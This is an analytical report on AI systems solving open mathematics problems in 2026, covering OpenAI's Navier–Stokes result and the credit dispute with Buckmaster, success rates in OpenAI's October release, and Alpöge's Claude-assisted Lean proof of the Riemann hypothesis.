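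In Gowers's terms, OpenAI avoided giving the hint "look for a disproof" by covering all four versions and paying to search for both a proof and a disproof. Enough computing power can replace any short hint this way, and OpenAI had plenty. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars".

OpenAI also gave a partial record of its failures. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes and the rest on other problems. The effort solved one of the six Millennium problems then open, but this isn't a fair success rate for the model, because staff took agents off the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

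### The work that both teams built on

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Alpöge had solved several closely related problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa combine infinitely many well-behaved layers into a flow that develops a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations.

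The remaining step was to find a way to keep the total force smooth, as the Millennium problem requires. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. For example, the curves 2^(−k) sin(4^k x) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on are all smooth, and their heights halve each time, but their steepest slopes double, and their sum is so jagged that it has no slope anywhere.

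Buckmaster and Alpöge took that step for the Euler equations, with help from Claude and several OpenAI models, and had a Lean proof by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first version a model wrote "the most horrendous I have ever read". Their project was an expert-guided collaboration, and they described it as one. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with its basic idea. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the Millennium problem, calls them the heroes of the story.

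OpenAI's agents could read the web, so they may have found the published papers themselves. That would be legitimate and wouldn't count as guidance from OpenAI's staff. But the statement "10,000 agents solved it in 88 hours" then leaves out years of human work on the method.

### The dispute with Buckmaster

In a public statement, Buckmaster disputes how OpenAI first described its work to him and Alpöge. He says OpenAI told them "very little human input" had gone into the proof, and that he saw a prompt containing only the problem. He says he learned during calls on 6 September that a whole team had been involved, that it had tried easier problems first, and that Codex had helped write the prompt. He also found the choice of a forced flow suspicious, because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that route and he doesn't believe a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement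 alone.

His other concern is whether OpenAI's new model trained on the drafts that Buckmaster and Alpöge had put into Codex throughout the project. He asked, and says he got no answer. He adds that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* takes its title from a remark he says he heard in a meeting with OpenAI employees. If the remark was made, it reflects on how the company treated him but doesn't show who or what found the proof.

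The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that OpenAI denies his account of how the work began. In its own account, OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem and points out that its own Euler result is for the unforced one. It thinks de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have improved its models, but "cannot rule out" the possibility.

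Smithsonian magazine quotes a stronger denial, which says that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. The two denials are compatible if they cover different periods. The pair had worked for most of a year, but their breakthrough on Euler came in mid-August. If the stronger denial is right, only their earlier and less successful drafts could have reached the model.

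The two sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing rumours and that its team used easier problems, including Euler. The table shows what remains unclear.

| Question | OpenAI's position | Buckmaster's position | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI know at the start? | Rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved | Information about the pair's work had reached the company | Dated messages about the rumours |
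| Why a forced flow? | Separate groups of agents covered all four versions | It was an unlikely route to find so quickly | Every prompt, with its time and the group that got it |
| How much did people steer? | They set warm-up problems, moved agents and shared insights | More than OpenAI first told him | The full log of prompts and messages, and the pages the agents opened |
| Did the pair's drafts affect training? | Unlikely, but not impossible | He doesn't know | An outside audit of the training data |

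OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts. Publishing them would let other people judge too, and could settle most of the argument about steering. Settling the question about training would still take an auditor with access to the training data and, with the pair's permission, to their drafts. Even a match between the two wouldn't prove that the model had needed the drafts. The best test would be to give only the problem statement to a version of the model trained on data from before the project. If it succeeded, the drafts were unnecessary, but a failure would mean little, because an older model might be too weak.

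The rumour itself may also have helped, though not as a mathematical hint. A team that believes somebody has just solved a problem has good reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. This shows that they too could get past their Euler result, but it does not show what OpenAI's system would have done without them.

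### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems or families of problems. This time it also disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems. The table converts the shares that Leech and colleagues give into approximate numbers of problems.

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 372 | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least some progress | 372 | 100% | 9% |
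| Fully solved | 234 | 63% | 6% |
| Complete Lean proof | 156 | 42% | 4% |

OpenAI had solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. McBurnett later rechecked all the Lean proofs for internal consistency. That check doesn't require understanding the proofs, and he says he didn't understand any of them, so he could not have compared their statements with the problems.

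OpenAI gave the number of attempts, which it hadn't done for its ten proofs of August, so readers can calculate that the system fully solved about one in 17 of the problems it tried. At that rate, a single success is poor evidence of reliability, but the system is still worth trying on many problems.

Counting the failed attempts also raises the cost of each solution. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost the same, the 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution.

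The rate depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. A list with more obscure questions would probably have produced a higher rate and less interesting results. But the human share during the work itself seems to have been small. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta Magazine's reporting that most of the results came from a single prompt. Readers can't confirm this for all the results, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten, with condensed summaries of the model's attempts.

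In May, Gowers was relieved that the model's unit distance result was a counterexample instead of a proof, because he could imagine a computer getting lucky after trying many constructions. Only 78 of the 372 results in the October release are counterexamples. Most of the others are proofs of general statements, which are much harder to explain as luck.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

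The volunteers made four checks. The statement was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so nobody had to trust a new translation. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, so a bug in any one of them is very unlikely to explain the result.

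Alpöge never said that Claude had worked alone on the most famous AI proof of the year. He wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude", as Yates reports, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Torres, Quanta describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. Because Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, readers can't tell whether his guidance was essential or merely saved time.

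The account of how Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in August is much more precise, and covers what people did and didn't do in two sentences. Claude ran largely on its own for eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. This was a different kind of task, because the theorem had already been proved.

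### The lesson of 2025

Many readers of the 2025 case reports concluded that models could search and assist but needed an expert to reach new results. Even in March 2026, Tao considered models useful assistants, not peers, according to OpenAI's Academy site. He found them better at scanning known methods than at producing deep original ideas.

One defence of this lesson is that it described the models of the time fairly well. In December 2025, Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems without guidance and produced only four apparently new solutions, and Gowers had not yet seen a model contribute decisively to his own work. On this view, the experts had judged the models correctly, and the models then improved.

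The criticism is that the case reports could not show that a model *needed* an expert, because an expert had helped in nearly all of them and nobody tested the model alone. The runs with less help that Bubeck mentioned suggest that an expert was not always needed, since OpenAI's internal models reached the best bound for gradient descent when given only the question.

The defence is right about what models usually did in 2025, as shown mainly by the sweeps. But the criticism of the word "needed" is also right, because people who relied on the case reports mistook the way experts were using the models for a limit on what the models could do.

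The unit distance proof is the clearest counterexample to the old lesson, since the model worked alone once it had the problem. The October release shows that this was not a fluke. The Jacobian, Navier–Stokes and Riemann results are weaker evidence because experts took part in all three. They are consistent with a more modest version of the lesson, that experts help models solve harder problems than the models could solve alone. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) reports that AI alone had solved five of one set of 49 open problems, and people working with AI had solved another five.

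### Choosing questions and understanding answers

Yang-Hui He, a mathematician at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, argues that people must still decide what is worth asking. His best evidence comes from the "Birch Test", which he helped to propose. To pass, an AI system must come up with a conjecture without human help, and the conjecture must be clear enough to state and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. He judges that no major conjecture has passed. But he is neutral on whether this will last, because solving open problems already takes creativity and he sees no reason why that creativity couldn't extend to creating new fields.

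Picking a problem from a list takes much less expertise than writing the list. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem, and Litt observes in the *Remarks* that the best autonomous results had come from "trawling through entire problem lists". Experts wrote those lists, some of them decades ago, so models depend on experts' past choices but don't necessarily need an expert to choose problems for them today.

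Claude's August result on the zeta function is slight evidence that a model can usefully change the question it is given. A staff member asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude failed but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. However, a person guided the investigation, and Claude didn't invent the new question, since mathematicians had been improving this figure for decades.

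The argument about understanding is stronger. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp and build on. They argue that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result gave an answer, but that a real solution requires both kinds of proof. They extend the argument to Alpöge's proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

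The word "empty" goes too far, because mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these now hold without the assumption, whether or not anyone understands why. But the distinction does identify work that Lean can't do. Anyone adapting the proof to a new problem has to know which ideas make it succeed.

AI proofs can be intelligible to people. The October release included a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. By symmetry, there are none below 1/8 except the well-understood trivial zeros, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip where the other zeros could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have made sense of the proof.

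But people explained the result. To show that experts are unnecessary for this step too, a model would have to write an explanation that specialists could follow without first rewriting it. For the Riemann hypothesis, that is still a long way off. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".
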